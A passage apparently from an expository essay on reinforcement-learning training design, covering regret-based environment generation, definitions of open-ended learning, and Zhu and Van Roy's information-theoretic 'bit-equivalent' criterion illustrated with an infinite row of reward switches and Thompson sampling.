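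Environment design removes the need to set weights, but it still requires a described space of environments and a reward. Some recent systems partly automate these as well. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ZeroGUI invents tasks for an app from its current screen and judges success from screenshots. But the hardest useful exercise for an agent may not be something its owner wants. Ye and colleagues treat the true distribution of user prompts as the target, and use regret because they assume that nobody knows this distribution. If it were known, they write, the creator could aim to match it directly. D is therefore still the target, even though it no longer generates the training tasks.

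### Learning without a last task

*Open-ended learning* goes further and aims at a process that never runs out of things to learn. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches what a system produces. The products have to be *novel*, so that later ones are harder to predict than earlier ones, and *learnable*, so that studying earlier ones helps the observer predict later ones. Random noise doesn't qualify because studying it doesn't help with prediction, and neither does a clock, because its behavior stays predictable. The definition doesn't need a distribution over tasks, but whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. According to the paper, novelty and learnability also don't guarantee coverage. For example, a system could keep producing novel, learnable floor plans for guesthouses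 without ever learning to answer a complaint.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They tie open-endedness to reward. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among actions whose rewards depend on unknown facts about its environment. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about those facts that an agent needs in order to choose actions with an expected reward of at least ρ:

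B(ρ) = the smallest I(facts; action) with E[reward] ≥ ρ

Here I is the *mutual information*, which measures how strongly the choice of action depends on the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

Most standard bandit problems fail this test. An assistant that chooses among eight standard replies needs at most 3 bits to identify the best one, so its bit-equivalent can't exceed 3 however long it learns. A problem with unlimited replies also fails if the replies' values are unrelated, because the bit-equivalent then grows at most logarithmically with time, to about 20 bits after a million choices.

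Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment in which useful learning never has to end. It contains an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward while it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16 per cent of the switches are worth turning on. The agent can turn on any finite number at once, so there are always more good switches to find, and each requires new information. *Thompson sampling*, a standard method that makes a plausible guess about every unknown and acts on it, fails here because its guess always includes infinitely many good switches. Restricting it to the first thousand switches makes it workable, but useful learning then eventually stops, whereas a modified version of the method keeps learning indefinitely.

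Yet this definition also contains a fixed distribution, although D now covers possible worlds instead of tasks. It represents the designer's uncertainty about the unknown facts before learning starts, and the expected reward is an average over it. The reward also comes with the environment, as it does in every method here that trains an agent to do well at something. For the row of switches, the reward is a sum that anyone can compute, but for the guesthouse, someone would have to say what the owner gains from each new thing the assistant learns.
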